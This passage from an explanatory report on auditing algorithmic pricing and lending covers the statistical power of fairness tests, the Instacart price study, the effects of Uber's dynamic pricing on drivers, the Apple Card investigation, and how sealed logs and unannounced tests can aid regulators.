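Small tests therefore often miss real differences. With 50 people in each group, a tester would detect the gap between 60% and 50% only about 17% of the time, so a company that cites a small test with "no significant difference" has shown very little. The formula also assumes random sampling, so adding more volunteers will not correct for the ways volunteers differ from everyone else.

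### When the system changes during the test

Suppose a tester checks 385 men and 385 women, half of each group before the lender updates its model on 1 June and half after:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| New version | 55% | 55% | None |
| Both together | 57.5% | 52.5% | 5 points |

The combined figures describe neither version. They also halve the gap, which cuts the chance of detecting it from 80% to about 29%. An update can also create a false gap. If the old version approves 60% of everyone and the new one 50%, a tester who checks men in May, before the update, and women in June, after it, will find a 10-point gap even though the lender treats men and women identically.

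Outsiders often don't know when an update happened. *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects US drivers' data to measure how Uber divides fares, found no public timetable for changes to Uber's pricing models. Uber says on its website that it may test pricing in ways it does not describe there, so two cities could have different models on the same day.

Testing both groups at the same moment keeps an update from creating a false gap between them, as long as the company assigns people to versions without regard to their group. A tester could also learn when the system changed by submitting the same files every week and watching for a different answer. For the lender in this example, submitting all 16 possible files would be enough. Version 2 changes the score on four of those files but the decision on only one, so a tester who sees only decisions and leaves out that file would miss the change.

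Once the tester knows when the version changed, they can analyse each version's results separately. Splitting the original 385 people per group between two versions leaves about 192 per group for each, and only a 51% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. To get back to 80%, the tester needs 385 people per group for each version.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a fair system undergoes 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The tester can keep the overall risk below 5% by dividing each test's false-alarm rate by 12, but then needs about 673 people in each group rather than 385.

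Testing with real borrowers creates another difficulty. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) notes that a credit application often leaves an inquiry on the applicant's file. Under version 1, recent inquiries add 2.5 points, so a volunteer who applied every month would partly be measuring the effect of her own applications.

### Different prices for the same groceries

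In September 2025, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and the nonprofit newsroom More Perfect Union tested whether Instacart showed everyone the same prices. In each of five tests, volunteers shopped at the same time for the same 18 to 20 items from one store, so a price difference could not come from the time of day, demand or an update between shoppers. The volunteers chose in-store pickup where they could, so that delivery would not affect the prices, and sent in screenshots without buying anything.

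Of the 437 people who submitted prices, 193 sent complete and correct evidence. Losing more than half would badly damage an opinion survey, but it matters less here because a missing screenshot is unlikely to depend on the price in it. Groundwork Collaborative found that 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. A dozen eggs at one store had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The totals for the whole basket varied less:

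| Store | Lowest total reported | Highest total reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative puts the average price variation at about 7% and estimates that it could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That seems too high for a typical family. The 7% looks like the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, so a family would pay an extra $1,200 only if it always got the most expensive basket and would otherwise have got the cheapest. Repeating the one-hour tests with the same people could show whether a shopper stays in the same price group from week to week, which a single test cannot.

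The study firmly establishes that prices differed, but not why. The researchers compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and, for some stores, past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could have been due to chance. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned shoppers to price groups at random, but 193 people across five tests are too few to rule out a modest effect of personal data. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, also notes that the study did not establish personal data as the cause.

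Instacart replied that only 10 retailers were running such tests, and that the tests were short and random and used no personal or demographic data. It added that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to set discounts. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate its prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding a charge, and testing how much to add.

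Both the regulator and the company responded quickly. *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart’s AI-led pricing tool* (Vimal, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information about Eversight, the software behind the tests. Instacart ended the programme on 22 December, according to *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (Associated Press, 2025). It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time and store would see the same prices, which anyone can check by running the test again.

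Whether a company uses personal data is harder to check from outside. In a September 2026 letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted that several companies it had approached own patents on technology that tracks shoppers' behaviour and demographics, but a patent shows only what a company could do. On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Instacart and Uber, to explain how they set prices. According to James, they have 45 days to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use. The orders are part of a study and contain no accusations of lawbreaking. Durbin (2026) reported in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* that Instacart again denied using shoppers' personal information to set prices. The FTC can now ask for internal evidence that no group of shoppers could collect.

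### What Uber drivers' own records showed

Uber used to charge UK passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, under which the fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Drivers could no longer see what their passengers had paid.

Binns and colleagues recovered this information from the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that made the data requests for the drivers. Each driver's data typically came in 40 to 45 files with no trip number to link them, so the researchers matched fares to payments by timestamp.

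| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Fares left for Uber per driver hour, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The third and fourth rows explain much of the later argument between the two sides. If Uber keeps 29% of four fares and 9% of a fifth, its mean share is 25%, even though it keeps more than that on four of the five. Uber kept over half of some fares and lost money on others. It also took a larger share of expensive fares, so it could earn more per hour with the same mean percentage. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation, but Binns and colleagues do not mention adjusting the last row, so general price rises could account for part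 of that increase.

Records covering several years make it possible to compare the same driver's earnings before and after the change. Of the 114 drivers with data for every month from a year before the change to a year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. Because the comparison follows the same people, a change in who was driving cannot explain their losses. Changes in demand, traffic or the number of other drivers still could, and Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Their volunteers are also a tiny part of a UK workforce of about 100,000, and people with complaints may have been more likely to join.

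The records also changed. In February 2022 the "original fare" field stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and it seems to have started again only when dynamic pricing arrived a year later. The researchers therefore have no figures for Uber's share in the year before the change they wanted to study. An auditor who had not checked the field with drivers might have thought that their pay had changed, when only the bookkeeping had.

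Changes in the recorded fields may also partly explain another result. To test whether drivers' experience had lost its value, Binns and colleagues fitted models to one year's trips and used them to predict pay in later years. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. A model fitted to 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one fitted to 2022 scored −54 on 2023. They attribute the collapse to dynamic pricing. Yet a model fitted to 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one fitted to 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made older patterns useless.

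Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that some claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said its average share had been stable for several years, which is consistent with the third row of the table. Uber now shows drivers its average share for the week, but Binns and colleagues note that it still does not show its share of each trip.

ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025) describes a formal letter from Worker Info Exchange demanding that Uber end dynamic pay. The group has since filed a claim in Amsterdam relating to about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. Drivers say that Uber has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber rejects the allegations and denies adjusting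 the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour. Past trip records cannot easily settle the dispute, because they mostly show what one driver earned for one trip. A simultaneous test like the one at Instacart would be more direct. Drivers could park together and compare their offers.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the decisions, said it based them on creditworthiness, according to AppleInsider's *Goldman Sachs cleared of Apple Card discrimination claims*. Complaints about two couples' limits could prompt an investigation, but they were not enough to show how the bank treated women in general.

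The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates the bank, could demand the records. It obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the complaints. It analysed the data by regression, which estimates how much a result differs between groups whose other recorded characteristics are the same. If half the applicants were women and about half of all applicants were approved, a sample this size could detect a gap of less than half a percentage point between men's and women's approval rates.

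In its March 2021 report, the New York State Department of Financial Services found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through neutral-looking rules with unequal effects. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

The size of the dataset makes this much stronger evidence than the tweets, but the published report contains no approval rates or regression results that others could check. The comparison was also limited to applicants with "equivalent credit characteristics." The department found couples in which only one spouse was named on the mortgage, which gave the other a thinner credit history. If this happens more often to women, a regression that compares women with thin histories to men with thin histories will show no disparity, even if women get lower limits overall. The department acknowledges in the report that lawful factors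 can make present scores reflect past discrimination.

The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank could name the factors, such as credit score, income, utilization or missed payments, and the decisions appeared consistent with its policy. The report does not describe anyone checking this information against the customers' own documents, so the applicant's denial would have passed the same review. The report does advise consumers to check their credit files, citing a 2013 FTC finding that 5% of people had errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

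Within days, the bank reviewed the files of the two women whose husbands had complained and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing. The department criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, and noted that federal law required lenders to give reasons for denials but not for the limits they set for approved applicants. Apple later published more about how the bank made decisions. In June 2020 the companies also started a programme that gave some rejected applicants steps towards approval. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

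### Unannounced tests and sealed records

A system can behave differently when its inputs reveal that someone is testing it. A company that expects an audit can also postpone an update or put its most careful employees on reviews that week. The Instacart volunteers avoided this by shopping through ordinary accounts. Some had to open new accounts, which a platform could treat differently, but the study found no meaningful difference between new and regular users at the stores where it checked.

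A regulator could test a lender the same way if a credit bureau helped create realistic files for invented borrowers. The regulator would need legal authority, and it should tell the lender afterwards so that the lender can keep the invented borrowers out of its training data.

Sealed decision records make an announced audit more useful. If the lender deposits a fingerprint of its tamper-evident log with an outside party every night, a regulator that arrives in June can ask for the records from March, which the lender wrote before it knew about the audit. The regulator can then compare the model versions, cutoffs and approval rates from before its visit with those during it.

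A regulator can also use unannounced applications to detect decisions missing from the log, which a fingerprint cannot do. Suppose the regulator sends 100 applications and later looks for them in the sealed log. If the lender leaves out 2% of its decisions at random, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 will be missing.

To find out how often card companies and bureaus get real people's figures wrong, the regulator would need volunteers who bring their own statements, because invented borrowers would not reveal these errors. If 5% of files contain a serious error, a test of 200 volunteers would find about 10, and each person affected would already have the document needed to correct it.
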